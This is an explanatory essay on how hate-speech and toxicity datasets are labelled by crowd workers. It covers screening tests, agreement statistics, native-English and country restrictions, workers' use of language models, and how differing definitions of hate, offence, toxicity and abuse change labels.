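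Phipps also objected that the comments came without the ones before them or the topic of the page, which rebalancing would not fix. Without that context, it is hard to tell a provocation from a reply to one. Phipps could not find out how workers had produced the contest's six labels, which included "threat", "obscene" and "identity hate". The paper by Wulczyn and colleagues describes only the question about personal attacks, so Phipps and Munro may have been judging the contest's labels by an account of how workers produced a different set. Lucas Dixon, one of the paper's authors, wrote under the post that he basically agreed with all of it and called the labelling scheme "a first approximation".

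### Other ways of selecting workers

Zampieri and colleagues had six experts label 300 tweets in a trial for OLID, their dataset of offensive tweets, partly to test the labelling scheme and partly to supply gold items for the crowd. Five annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.83 on whether a tweet was offensive, but on only 21 tweets. If half of those were offensive, one more three-to-two split would have lowered kappa by about 0.06. For the main job, the researchers hired workers with experience on the platform and discarded the labels of anyone who fell below an unstated threshold on the gold items.

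The first two workers then agreed on about 60% of tweets. Agreeing meant giving the same answers on whether the tweet was offensive, whether it had a target and what kind of target it was. Even by that strict standard, 60% is low. Two people labelling at random, at the rates found in the finished dataset, would agree on about 49% of tweets, mainly because two-thirds of the tweets are not offensive. That implies a kappa of roughly (0.60 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 0.2. The experts' 0.83 is not directly comparable because it covers only whether a tweet is offensive, and it does not measure how consistent the crowd's labels are.

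Gold items can also reveal a problem with the instructions. A later CrowdFlower job collected Wikipedia conversations that began politely and ended in a personal attack. The researchers used 82 gold conversations, half of which contained an attack, and the platform blocked workers who missed at least 20% of them. In trial runs, many workers counted attacks on groups, or on Wikipedia itself, as personal attacks, which the researchers had not intended. They added a question about who the target was and used the answers to filter the labels, rather than relying on the test to exclude these workers. They kept a conversation only if all three workers saw an attack on another participant, which left 435 of 3,218 candidates. This rule produces clear examples but probably excludes many of the subtler attacks.

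For *Ruddit*, Hada, Sudhir and colleagues (2021) showed workers four Reddit comments at a time and asked which was the most offensive and which the least, instead of asking whether a comment was offensive. A comment's score is the share of times workers chose it as the most offensive minus the share of times they chose it as the least. The job was open to people in the United States with high approval rates. The researchers answered about 5% of the items themselves and used these as gold items. If a worker's accuracy on them fell below 70%, the researchers discarded all of that worker's answers and paid others to redo the work.

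The instructions in this job encouraged workers to follow their instincts, which conflicts with testing them against right answers. Asking workers to compare comments reduces this conflict, because almost everyone would rank a death wish as more offensive than a thank-you note, even if they disagree about what counts as offensive. But if a gold item lacks such a clear contrast, for example because all four comments are mildly rude, the test again measures whether a worker shares the researchers' taste.

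Hada and colleagues report a split-half reliability of 0.88. To get this figure, they randomly divided the answers for each group of four comments into two halves, calculated scores from each half and correlated the two sets of scores, repeating this 100 times. The result looks much better than the Wikipedia alpha of 0.45, but it describes averages. Each comment received 48 judgements, so each half had 24. A standard formula, the Spearman-Brown formula, converts the reliability of an average of k judgements, r_k, into that of a single one, r_1:

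r_1 = r_k / (k − (k − 1) × r_k)

With k = 24 and r_k = 0.88, r_1 is about 0.24. This conversion is rough because it treats all 24 judgements as interchangeable, but it shows that stable scores can come from workers who often disagree. That supports collecting many judgements, but gives little reason to attribute the 0.88 to the gold test.

The strictest selection was for *How Hateful are Movies?* (von Boguszewski, Moin and colleagues, 2021), a study of film subtitles. The researchers recruited 100 people on Mechanical Turk, all with approval rates above 95% and more than 5,000 approved tasks. Each labelled 40 subtitles that experts had already marked as hateful, offensive or normal. The researchers kept the 13 most accurate, though they later replaced two of them with the next best. A ranking like this partly reflects luck. If all 100 had a true accuracy of 80%, about 16 would still be expected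 to get at least 35 of the 40 right.

Three workers labelled each of the 10,688 subtitles in the main job, and they agreed on 81%. Because most subtitles are harmless, three people labelling at random at the dataset's overall rates would agree on about 60%. Von Boguszewski and colleagues later examined 60 subtitles that the workers had called normal and a classifier had called hateful, and judged the classifier right on roughly a third. Those 20 or so mistakes are a small share of the roughly 9,000 subtitles labelled normal, but the workers found only about 300 hateful ones. On these figures, the hand-picked workers missed at least 6% of the hateful subtitles.

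For *COBRA Frames*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) tested 300 candidates in the United States and Canada and admitted 109. Their workers mostly checked text written by a language model, including explanations of why a statement might offend someone in a particular setting. The researchers therefore tested whether candidates understood the parts of such an explanation and also read their suggested corrections.

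Zhou and colleagues wanted a diverse group. Of the 109 people they admitted, 64 described themselves as liberal, 21 as conservative and 24 as neutral, and 40 said they belonged to a minority. They give no such breakdown for the 191 who failed, so readers cannot tell whether the test favoured liberals or more liberals applied.

Pairs of workers judging the explanations agreed 89% of the time, and Zhou and colleagues report a free-marginal kappa of 0.78. This measure assumes 50% chance agreement on yes-or-no judgements, however often workers say yes. In this job, all three workers accepted 84% of the explanations and at least two accepted 97%, so the average acceptance rate was about 94%. Two people accepting explanations at random at that rate would agree 88% of the time, which puts Krippendorff's alpha at only about 0.1. The workers may still have been excellent, but when nearly every item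 has the same answer, we can't tell from their agreement whether they would notice a bad one.

| | Workers admitted | Test | Agreement or reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wulczyn and colleagues | About 98% of those who took the quiz | 10-item quiz, then 10% gold; 70% needed | Alpha of 0.45 |
| Zampieri and colleagues | Experienced platform users | Gold from an expert trial; threshold not stated | Full agreement on about 60% of tweets |
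| Hada and colleagues | US residents with high approval rates | About 5% gold; 70% needed | Split-half reliability of 0.88 |
| von Boguszewski and colleagues | 13 of 100 | 40-item pilot; most accurate kept | Agreement on 81% of subtitles |
| Zhou and colleagues | 109 of 300 | Test of understanding | Pairwise agreement of 89% on explanations |

The last column doesn't show which test worked best, because the projects asked different questions about different texts and measured agreement in different ways.

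### What datasets leave unreported

*Web(er) of Hate* covers 135 datasets of hateful or abusive text in 36 languages, and for 69 of these, quality checks are unreported or unclear. Only 12 datasets report testing their annotators, whether with a screening test, hidden test items or attention checks, and 10 report selecting annotators by approval rate or location. These numbers are low partly because only 29 of the datasets used crowdsourcing. A small team that works together can settle hard cases in meetings, as the builders of 24 datasets did.

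Reporting on the annotators is no better. *Web(er) of Hate* found no demographic information for 78 datasets and a mention of the annotators' language for only 32. For about three-quarters of the datasets it reviewed, readers therefore cannot tell how many annotators were native speakers, so they cannot make the comparison by first language that Munro suggested for the Wikipedia data.

More basically, none of the projects described above compared labels collected with and without gold items. Each reports results for only one set of controls, so it is unclear how those controls affected the labels. For example, the 0.45 in the Wikipedia job might have been 0.44 without the quiz, or 0.30 without any gold items.

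Hada and colleagues came closest to having the data for such a comparison, since they discarded some workers' answers and then collected new ones for the same items. Comparing the two sets would show how much the exclusions changed the scores, but not whether the new scores were better, because the researchers excluded workers for disagreeing with the researchers' own answers. A proper test would randomly assign workers to a job with gold items or to the same job without them, then compare both sets of labels with an outside standard. For a prescriptive job, that standard could be the decisions of trained moderators. For a descriptive job, it could be a large survey of the people whose opinions the requester wants. If the test compared only agreement, the job with gold items could score higher simply because dissenters had been removed.

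### When workers use language models

A worker who passes the task to a language model may get the gold items and attention checks right without reading the text.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen workers use language models. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, perhaps because they had run more studies or were better at noticing it. The true shares may be lower, because people who had met the problem were probably more likely to respond, or higher, because some researchers may have missed it. Nine of the 155 said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

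The signs of model use that the 44 researchers mentioned most often were a machine-like writing style and an unusually fast completion time (28 researchers each). In labelling jobs, a click on "hate speech" has no writing style, so requesters can only check timing and other behaviour. Undetected model use may even make labels look better, because workers who consult the same model will tend to give the same answer. This raises agreement even though the labels reflect one model's judgement instead of the several people's judgement the requester paid for.

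Of the 44, 41 had expected workers to use models and 31 had taken precautions. The most common precautions were warnings (21) and attention checks (19). Attention checks seem a weak defence, judging by a study of hotel advertising. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, asked 124 Prolific workers to mark errors in short promotional lines about hotels. The researchers paid a bonus to workers who passed two attention checks, one of which praised the view across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. All the workers were native English speakers from the United Kingdom or the United States with approval rates above 90%.

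Only 24% of the workers passed. Two language models, Gemma 3 and o3-mini, also took an attention check and passed it. Both date from early 2025, so newer models would presumably do at least as well. Experts found no real error in 32 of 60 passages that the workers had marked as wrong. The hotel descriptions were long, and Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked information as wrong when they could not find it quickly. Short offensive posts don't have that problem, so the 24% pass rate probably does not apply to them. But the result shows that native English and a high approval rate do not guarantee careful work.

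A check that models pass and most people fail would select for workers who use models. Suppose 10% of workers use a model that always passes, and 24% of the others pass. Model users would then make up 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.24), or 32%, of those who remain. An easier check that 95% of the others pass would still let every model user through, but would raise their share only to 10.5%.

Some researchers have therefore added other safeguards. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026) recruited people on Prolific to judge how distressed Reddit users were when they wrote their posts. Each candidate first labelled ten practice posts, chosen because three earlier annotators had been highly confident about them. Anyone who got more than three wrong could not continue, the same standard as in the Wikipedia quiz. Three attention checks in each batch of 30 posts told participants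 which label to choose, and the researchers excluded the work of anyone who failed two. To discourage AI use, they prohibited it in the instructions, added technical obstacles to automated tools and monitored behaviour during the task.

At the screening stage, these safeguards flagged 38% of the people who began the study, whereas the Wikipedia quiz had excluded 2% nearly a decade earlier. The two figures measure different things, and a flag does not prove that someone used a model. Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge that no procedure can fully rule out model use. If many of the flags were false, the study turned away many honest people, who may not have been a random selection. Someone who looks up an unfamiliar phrase or uses a translation tool can behave much like someone consulting a chatbot. Six respondents to the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues considered language models acceptable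 as an aid for non-native speakers. In an English labelling job, a strict ban on language models might therefore exclude some of the same people as a native-English restriction.

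## Comparing labels by workers' first language and country

A ban on language models may unintentionally exclude non-native speakers, whereas a native-English restriction excludes them deliberately because the requester wants workers who will notice slang, sarcasm and coded insults. Someone who learned English at school may know every word in "bless your heart" without realising that it can be an insult in the American South. Many native speakers in Britain wouldn't realise it either, so the restriction's usefulness depends on what it checks, such as first language or country.

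### What each version of the restriction checks

Prolific lets requesters filter workers by first language, fluent languages, nationality, country of birth and current country of residence. It verifies residence but relies on workers' own answers for the rest. Workers don't have to state their first language, so the filter misses native speakers who left the question blank. Fluency and first language are separate filters (Prolific, *How do I prescreen for participants who are fluent in multiple languages?*), so a requester who only needs people who understand English can admit fluent non-native speakers.

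Requesters on Mechanical Turk probably often used workers' location as a proxy for their language. Amazon's *Selecting eligible workers* lists location among the most commonly used qualifications, along with past work and approval rate.

*Lie for a Dime* (2017) reports four studies on Mechanical Turk in which a substantial number of workers misrepresented themselves to get into a study. Some could see the entry condition, and others inferred it after an earlier study had turned them away. Wessling, Huber and Netzer found that as many as 80% of those who completed a study had misrepresented themselves, and that the problem was worst when researchers wanted a rare group.

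The rarer native English speakers are among applicants, the larger the share of admitted workers who lied about being one. Suppose 18% of applicants are native speakers, as in the Wikipedia job, and one in ten of the others falsely claims to be. Those who lied then make up 31% of the workers admitted. If 75% of applicants are native speakers, the same rate of lying results in a share of 3%. Prolific hides each study's filters from workers, which makes it harder to lie to get into a particular study, but a worker may still guess that claiming English as a first language brings more work.

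Verified residence is harder to fake, but it doesn't show a worker's first language. All six workers who stayed to the end of the TikTok study in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* lived in Germany, but two of them had first languages other than German (Portuguese and Japanese), though they were highly proficient in German.

A few projects check language skill directly. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) screened a team of 36 for native or near-native proficiency and familiarity with local usage. Such screening admits people who became proficient later in life.

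| Version | What it checks | Likely mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported first language | What the worker entered in a profile | Admits people who lie; excludes fluent non-native speakers |
| Country of residence | Where the worker lives now | Admits recent arrivals; excludes native speakers abroad |
| Nationality | Which citizenship the worker reports | Admits citizens who grew up elsewhere; excludes long-term residents |
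| Language test | Whether the worker understands the test items | Admits people who get help from a language model; misses slang outside the test |

Even an honest native speaker may know only one variety of English. In *Social acquisition context matters*, a study of brain responses to swear words, speakers of American English recognised British taboo words less accurately than any other type of word tested, and more slowly than American taboo words. They generally understood the British words but rated their meanings as less familiar than those of the other words. An American worker may therefore judge British insults poorly, but would pass every filter in the table except a suitable language test.

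### Classifiers trained on native and non-native labels

In 2017 Munro suggested comparing the Wikipedia labels by the workers' demographics. Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh did this for gender, age, education and first language in *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics* (2020). They had demographic data for 2,190 of the 4,053 workers.

For first language, they selected the 2,547 comments that at least six native and six non-native speakers had labelled, and set aside 509 of them for testing. They then made three versions of the labels. One combined the labels of six randomly chosen native speakers, another used six non-native speakers, and a mixed version used three of each. They trained 20 classifiers on each version, drawing new workers every time, and tested each classifier against all three versions. The score was F1, which combines precision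 (the share of flagged comments that are attacks) with recall (the share of attacks that the classifier flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Labels used for training | Tested on native labels | Tested on non-native labels | Tested on mixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 0.814 | 0.818 | 0.816 |
| Non-native | 0.768 | 0.786 | 0.764 |
| Mixed | 0.783 | 0.778 | 0.772 |

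Al Kuwatly and colleagues conclude that native English speakers seem generally better at identifying personal attacks. In the middle column, classifiers trained on native speakers' labels predicted even non-native speakers' labels better than classifiers trained on non-native labels did. This gives the conclusion some support, because if the two groups merely had different standards, the classifiers trained on non-native labels should have been best at predicting those labels.

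But labels that train a better classifier are not necessarily more correct. The classifiers trained on native speakers' labels caught more of the attacks in every test set, while both kinds were about equally good at leaving harmless comments alone. A slightly lower cut-off for labelling a comment an attack could produce that pattern. Suppose 100 of the 509 test comments are attacks. A classifier that finds 70 of them and raises 12 false alarms has an F1 of 0.77. With a lower cut-off, the same classifier might find 80 and raise 16 false alarms, which would increase its F1 to 0.82. At either cut-off, it would be right about at least 96% of the harmless comments.

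Small classifiers often flag too few attacks when attacks are rare in their training data. If native speakers used the "attack" label a little more freely, the classifiers trained on their labels would have had more examples of attacks and flagged more comments, whether or not the extra labels were right. AUC, the measure that Wulczyn and colleagues used, does not depend on a cut-off and would have helped distinguish these explanations.

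The results for education show the risk of making such a gap an entry condition. Classifiers trained on labels from workers with a high school education or less scored 0.873 on the mixed test set, against 0.839 for those trained on labels from workers with more education. The reasoning that favours native speakers would therefore also exclude workers educated beyond high school.

Researchers can't assign workers a first language at random, so the native speakers may also have differed from the others in age, education or country. Al Kuwatly and colleagues found differences by age and education, but they examined each trait separately, so some of the apparent effect of first language could be due to another trait.

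The comments were also unusual, because the comparison needed at least twelve labels per comment and comments usually had ten. The selected comments make up about 2% of the corpus, and some may come from the set that Wulczyn and colleagues used to compare one panel of ten workers with another. Al Kuwatly and colleagues got very similar results when they repeated their experiments without requiring both groups to have labelled the same comments. This eases the worry about the small sample, but in the repeated experiments the groups' comments could differ as well as their workers.

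The p-value of 0.001 comes from comparing the F1 scores of the 20 classifiers in each group, all of which used the same comments and drew on the same pool of workers. It indicates that chance variation from retraining and resampling is unlikely to explain the gap, but not that new workers or new comments would produce the same gap. Training 200 classifiers per group would have made the p-value far smaller, even with no new labels.

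The classifiers are also old. Al Kuwatly and colleagues used DistilBERT, a 2019 language model that is a smaller version of BERT. A larger current model starts with much more information about insults, so its results might depend less on who labelled 2,000 training comments, but testing this would require a new experiment.

### Which group agrees more

The non-native speakers in the Wikipedia job agreed with one another slightly more than the native speakers did, with an alpha of 0.50 against 0.46. However, their labels trained weaker classifiers, so a requester who chose the group with higher agreement would have got the worse training data. Perhaps non-native speakers rely more on obvious signs such as swear words, while native speakers also react to sarcasm and then differ over how serious it is. The difference in agreement is small, though, and may not be meaningful.

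*NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) found the opposite order, with an alpha of 0.40 among native English speakers and 0.27 among everyone else. Unpaid volunteers labeled 300 posts from Dynahate, an existing hate speech dataset. They were recruited through LabintheWild, a site where people take part in experiments to learn about themselves. One likely reason the results differ is that CrowdFlower's gold test had already filtered the Wikipedia workers. Another is that non-native speakers are not a single group, and the volunteers for the whole project came from 87 countries.

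Native speakers' average ratings also matched Dynahate's own labels better, with a correlation of 0.70 against 0.46. Part of this gap arises because native speakers supplied about 12 ratings per post and non-native speakers only 3.4, and averaging more ratings reduces noise. Putting the two alphas into the Spearman-Brown formula gives a rough correction. Non-native speakers' correlation would be only about 0.55 even if their underlying views matched Dynahate's labels as closely as native speakers' views did. This leaves roughly 0.09 of the 0.24 gap unexplained.

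Santy and colleagues found that datasets tend to align with the kind of people who first labelled them. If a requester uses Dynahate as the standard, people who resemble its original annotators will look like the best workers. A better match with its labels therefore doesn't make native speakers more accurate.

### Five English-speaking countries

Country filters exclude workers from other countries even if they are native English speakers. To study how much this matters, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, built CREHate, a set of 1,580 posts labelled by annotators from Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. They took 980 posts from an existing, largely American dataset and collected 150 from each of the other four countries.

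Workers had to be citizens and residents of the country they represented and to have spent most of their lives there. This is stricter than a location filter, but it does not test for first language, since English is an official language in Singapore and South Africa but not everyone's main one. After reading definitions and examples, five workers from each country labelled each post as hate or non-hate, and the majority choice became that country's label.

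The label was the same in all five countries for 56.2% of the posts. Agreement between pairs of countries averaged 78.8% and ranged from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain. Most workers in Australia, Britain and South Africa labelled a post containing a slur for Aboriginal Australians as hate. Most in Singapore and the United States did not, so a requester who admitted only Americans would have recorded it as not hate.

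Some of this disagreement would have appeared even if country made no difference, because the majority label from a panel of five depends on who is on it. To measure this effect, Lee and colleagues drew two groups of five labels at random from all 25 for each post, regardless of country, and compared the majorities. They repeated this 100,000 times. The random groups agreed on about 81% of posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Agreement between Singapore and South Africa was 8.4 standard deviations below that average, and agreement between Australia and Britain was 3.2 above it, so chance is very unlikely to explain either gap.

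The differences between countries are real but fairly small. The average pair of countries agreed about two percentage points less often than random groups, and the most distant pair differed on 26% of posts, compared with 19% for random groups. If mixing the countries reduced every kind of split in proportion, about 61% of posts would have been unanimous instead of 56%. Most of the disagreement behind CREHate's headline figure would remain without national differences.

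Some of the gap between Singapore and South Africa may also be noise from disagreement within each country. Workers in these two countries agreed with each other least among the five countries, with alphas of 0.34 and 0.35, compared with 0.46 in the United States. When workers in a country disagree more, its majority label is more likely to change from one panel to another. Workers in the two countries also came from different platforms, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that using one platform per country may have biased the results.

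Two of the researchers then examined 400 of the 692 posts that the countries had labelled differently to find out why. They attributed 44.3% of the disagreements to ambiguity and 37.5% to subjectivity. Sarcasm was the most common specific cause, followed by personal bias on divisive topics. Other posts, such as one about the repeal of "377A", Singapore's former law against sex between men, lacked information that a foreigner would need. Countries agreed on 80% of the older, mostly American posts, compared with 76% of the newly collected local ones.

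The difference in how workers read sarcasm supports one of the reasons for a native-English restriction. But limiting the task to native speakers would not have given workers the knowledge they lacked about 377A. A Singaporean who learned English as a second language would probably understand that post better than most native speakers in Ohio.

### Countries and individuals

For *Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, but More by Individual*, Salminen, Veronesi and colleagues (2018) had crowd workers in 50 countries rate the toxicity of the same set of comments, collecting 18,125 ratings. Differences between countries were highly significant, but ratings varied more between individuals.

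For *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2024), Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and colleagues asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate how offensive comments were on a five-point scale. All reported a high level of English, though many were presumably not native speakers. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, country for 2.9% and wider region for 0.7%. Regional differences were somewhat smaller, but remained, when participants received a definition of extreme offensiveness.

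The regional averages don't divide neatly between native and non-native English speakers. Participants in Australia and New Zealand averaged 0.80, the same as those in China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam together, while participants in three Arab countries averaged 1.19. The East Asian average depends heavily on China, whose participants gave unusually low ratings and were mostly between 30 and 50, so the tie is weak evidence that the two regions rate alike.

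A country effect of 3% can still matter, because adding workers from the same country tends to average out their individual differences but not a tendency they all share. When eleven workers from one country rate a comment, individual differences contribute about as much to the uncertainty of the average rating as country and region do (39.5 / 11 ≈ 3.6). With three workers, individual differences contribute far more. For a requester who collects a few labels per post, the main concern is therefore which individuals do the labeling, while a large opinion survey needs workers from the right countries.

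Individual differences also reflect how people use rating scales, since some avoid the top of a scale whatever they are rating. But Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues found that some of the variation followed people's moral values. Participants who cared more than their compatriots about protecting others from harm gave higher ratings, by 0.14 for each point on a five-point measure of that concern. A country's average level of concern had no significant effect.

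### The same people in two languages

Comparing native with non-native speakers always means comparing different people. Bilingual workers make it possible to change the language and keep the person.

There was good reason to expect workers' first language to affect their labels. Research on the "foreign language effect" suggests that people can make different moral judgements in a second language, and bilinguals often feel that swear words are weaker in it. A study in Poland, *Second Language as an Exemptor from Sociocultural Norms. Emotion-Related Language Choice Revisited*, found that people translating into English, their second language, chose more offensive words than the originals (mean offensiveness 3.35, against 3.06). A non-native worker might therefore fully understand an English insult and still find it milder than a native speaker would.

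For *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (2023), Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran recruited 30 native German speakers on Prolific who were also fluent in English. Each labelled 96 texts as hateful or not, half in English and half in careful German translations. At least two weeks later, they labelled the same texts again, half in the same language as before and half in the other. The researchers analysed labels from the 22 people who completed both rounds and passed every attention check.

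Switching languages did not make workers' labels less stable overall. Workers repeated their earlier label 72.3% of the time when the language stayed the same and 76.9% when it changed. If people judged hate differently in their second language, they should have been more consistent when the language stayed the same, and eight of the 22 workers were.

Abercrombie and colleagues suspect that 96 texts were too few to separate the effect of language from other factors. So many labels changed anyway that a modest shift would have been easy to miss. The experiment gives no reason to exclude fluent speakers like its participants, but it can't show how people with weaker English would handle slang.

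Two different workers gave the same label 64.2% of the time, while one worker agreed with their own earlier label only 74.5% of the time. Much of the apparent difference between two people, or between small panels from two countries, may therefore come from workers who would answer differently if asked again a month later.

### Whose judgement the restriction keeps

The case for a native-English restriction is strongest in prescriptive work, because a worker who misses a coded insult cannot apply the requester's rule to it, however clear the rule is. *LLM-C3MOD* (2025), a study of Korean hate speech, found that non-native moderators were less accurate than native ones. But the comparison was uneven, because the three non-native moderators judged 28 posts, most of which needed cultural knowledge, while the native speakers' accuracy came from a full dataset with many easier posts. The researchers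 caution against attributing the whole gap to the moderators' limitations.

In descriptive work, restricting the task to native English speakers makes sense if the requester wants to know what native speakers in one country think. If the classifier will judge posts by people all over the world, the restriction excludes many of those people from the sample.

Annotators within a single country can also differ widely. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States about their attitudes and had them rate 15 posts, five of which expressed prejudice against Black people without using swear words. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated those five posts as less racist (correlation −0.57). Differences in racist beliefs account statistically for roughly a third of the variation between people's average ratings. Political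 conservatism and support for unrestricted speech were also associated with lower ratings.

A smaller study by Sap and colleagues, with 173 people and 571 posts, found the same association with racist beliefs. Both studies show that requesters can restrict a job to one country and still get very different labels depending on who accepts it, but neither can prove that the beliefs caused the ratings.

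Native English speakers may also judge other native speakers unfairly, for example by mistaking another dialect for rudeness. In the same research, people who scored higher on racist beliefs tended to rate posts in African American English as more offensive. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), earlier work found that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to flag tweets in that dialect, and that annotators flagged fewer of them when told the likely dialect.

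Whether a rater belongs to the targeted group can also affect labels. *ModelCitizens* (2025) found that raters outside the targeted group rated posts about Asian people as less toxic than Asian participants did, but rated posts about Black people, women and LGBTQ+ people as more toxic than members of those groups did. Requesters therefore can't correct outsiders' labels by shifting them all in one direction. *Who and What?* (2026) found that age differences also depend on the post, with hateful words affecting older annotators' labels more than younger annotators'.

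Dropping the native-English restriction doesn't automatically broaden the range of opinion. *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) relied on 16 annotators, most of them non-native speakers with professional English, but all 16 were men from one country with training in machine learning. Even when a pool is international, the effect of annotators' country may go untested. In the data that *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) used to study sexism, only 73 of the 302 people who labelled English tweets came from English-speaking countries. English tweets were less likely than Spanish ones to be labelled sexist, and the researchers suggest that annotators' familiarity with local idiom may have played a part. The comparison can't isolate that effect because the tweets and languages also differed.

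A more useful approach is to match workers to the posts. For *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) sampled tweets from the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya, where people tweet mainly in English. They recruited three annotators for each country or language and trained them on strict guidelines until they reached an alpha of 0.7. Many native-English filters would exclude a worker from Delhi, who is more likely than a native speaker from Denver to recognise a caste insult or the word "presstitute". Santy and colleagues give this term of abuse for journalists as an example of what American-made tools can miss.

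All three annotators agreed on 93.4% of the tweets in Tonneau and colleagues' full dataset, but this is weak evidence for their method because harmful tweets were rare. If 95% of tweets were neutral, three people who each labelled a random 95% of tweets "neutral" would all choose that label for about 86% of the dataset.

When matching isn't possible, a requester can test understanding separately from judgement. A screening question could ask who a sarcastic post is mocking, or what a slang term means, without asking whether the post is offensive. Fluent speakers from any country could pass, whatever they consider offensive. Gold items usually test both at once, so a worker who marks a sarcastic insult as harmless may have missed the sarcasm, or may have understood it and not found it offensive.

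## Comparing labels given under different definitions

A worker who understands a sarcastic insult still has to decide whether it counts as hateful, offensive or toxic. The requester's definition should determine this, but even a quite mild post can meet one definition of a label and not another.

### The choices inside a definition

*Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen et al., 2022) divides a definition of hate speech into five choices: which groups it covers, whether it covers socially dominant groups, whether the speaker's identity matters, what kind of negative reference a post must make to the group, and what harm the post could lead to. The table below uses invented posts to show how changing one choice changes a post's label, assuming the post meets the rest of the definition.

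| Choice | Post | Hate speech if the definition... | Not hate speech if it... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target groups | "Pensioners shouldn't be allowed to drive." | lists age | lists only race, religion and gender |
| Social status | "Men are hopeless with babies." | protects every gender | leaves out dominant groups |
| Perpetrator | "We Scots are too mean to buy a round." | ignores who is speaking | exempts people who mock their own group |
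| Negative reference | "They should lock you up," sent to a Muslim | accepts any threat to a member of the group | requires the post to refer to the group |
| Consequence | "Men are hopeless with babies." | includes insults to a group | requires incitement to hatred or violence |

Khurana and colleagues consider reference to a group essential to hate speech. They would treat "They should lock you up" as a threat, and as hate speech only if the post ties the threat to the person's group, for example by adding a slur. By contrast, the guideline in *BEEP! Korean Corpus of Online News Comments for Toxic Speech Detection* (2020) also counts severe insults to an individual as hate, so a vicious comment about one actor can count even if it mentions no group.

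Khurana and colleagues also checked which criteria 20 English datasets specify. Eighteen list the groups covered, six define the kind of reference a post must contain, and four include only non-dominant groups. None has a criterion for the perpetrator, understandably, since workers usually see only the text. A requester may leave a choice open on purpose, for instance to learn which groups people regard as targets. In a prescriptive job, though, workers will make that choice differently, and the dataset will mix several definitions under one label.

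Even after a requester settles all five choices, questions of degree remain. Khurana and colleagues point out that "Throw tomatoes at them!" and a call to shoot people both incite violence. A worker needs examples to know whether the requester wants both labelled.

### Hatred, profanity and driving people away

Workers judge quite different things under the definitions used for the best-known English datasets. Schöpke-Gonzalez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Using Off-the-Shelf Harmful Content Detection Models*, sort the parts of such definitions by whether they describe the commenter's intention, the comment itself or its effect on readers.

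| Label | Core of the wording | What the worker has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (Davidson and colleagues) | Hatred towards a targeted group, or intent to humiliate its members | The author's intention and target |
| Offensive (OLID) | Any profanity, or a veiled or direct insult or threat | Mainly the words in the post |
| Toxic (Jigsaw) | Rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make someone leave | The effect on other people |

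OLID's wording includes harmless swearing but can exclude a comment that Jigsaw's includes. "I won't read your evidence, so stop posting it" contains no profanity, insult or threat, but a worker might call it toxic because it is unreasonable and could well end a discussion. A post describing immigrants as an inferior race is hate speech wherever it appears, but whether it is toxic under Jigsaw's wording depends on which readers the worker has in mind, because people in a forum where every member agrees with the post might not leave.

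Like Perspective, *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) has a separate label for profanity, so a worker can record a swear word without calling the comment toxic. The template in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) also distinguishes "toxic" comments, which are somewhat likely to make a user leave, from "very toxic" ones, which are very likely to.

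Some labels have no definition. Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues note that Davidson and colleagues defined hate speech for their workers but did not define "offensive", the label for posts that fell between hate speech and harmless content.

### Offensive posts relabelled for abuse

If OLID's wording is as broad as it looks, a narrower definition should exclude many of its offensive posts. Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2020), in *I Feel Offended, Don't Be Abusive!*, tested this by relabelling them as abusive or not. They defined abuse as hurtful language that a speaker uses to insult or offend another person or group over personal qualities, appearance, social status, opinions or actions. This definition excludes swearing at nobody in particular. They also told annotators to mark a post as not abusive if its meaning depended on missing context, or if the abuse appeared only in a quotation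 the poster did not endorse.

In the resulting dataset, AbuseEval, 2,749 of the 4,400 offensive posts in OLID's training set (62%) are labelled abusive, as are 178 of the 240 offensive posts in the test set (74%).

Profanity aimed at nobody explains only a small part of this drop. Of the 1,651 training posts that Caselli and colleagues rejected, OLID's workers had marked only 330 as untargeted. They had marked the other 1,321 as targeted, though sometimes the target was an organisation or an issue, which the new definition does not cover. The rule about missing context removed others, such as "I miss you bitch!!", which may be friendly.

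In the relabelling, Caselli and colleagues also judged as abusive 194 training posts that OLID's workers had marked as untargeted. The new definition requires abuse to have a target, so the two sets of annotators must have read these posts differently. The difference between the definitions of "offensive" and "abusive" cannot explain this disagreement.

Crowd workers labelled OLID, while Caselli and colleagues labelled AbuseEval themselves. None of the AbuseEval annotators was a native English speaker, and they looked up unfamiliar slang in Urban Dictionary. In a trial on 100 posts, three of them reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61. They discussed their disagreements, labelled the same posts again and reached 0.86. The second figure shows that they could agree after discussion, but not that a newcomer would interpret the guideline the same way.

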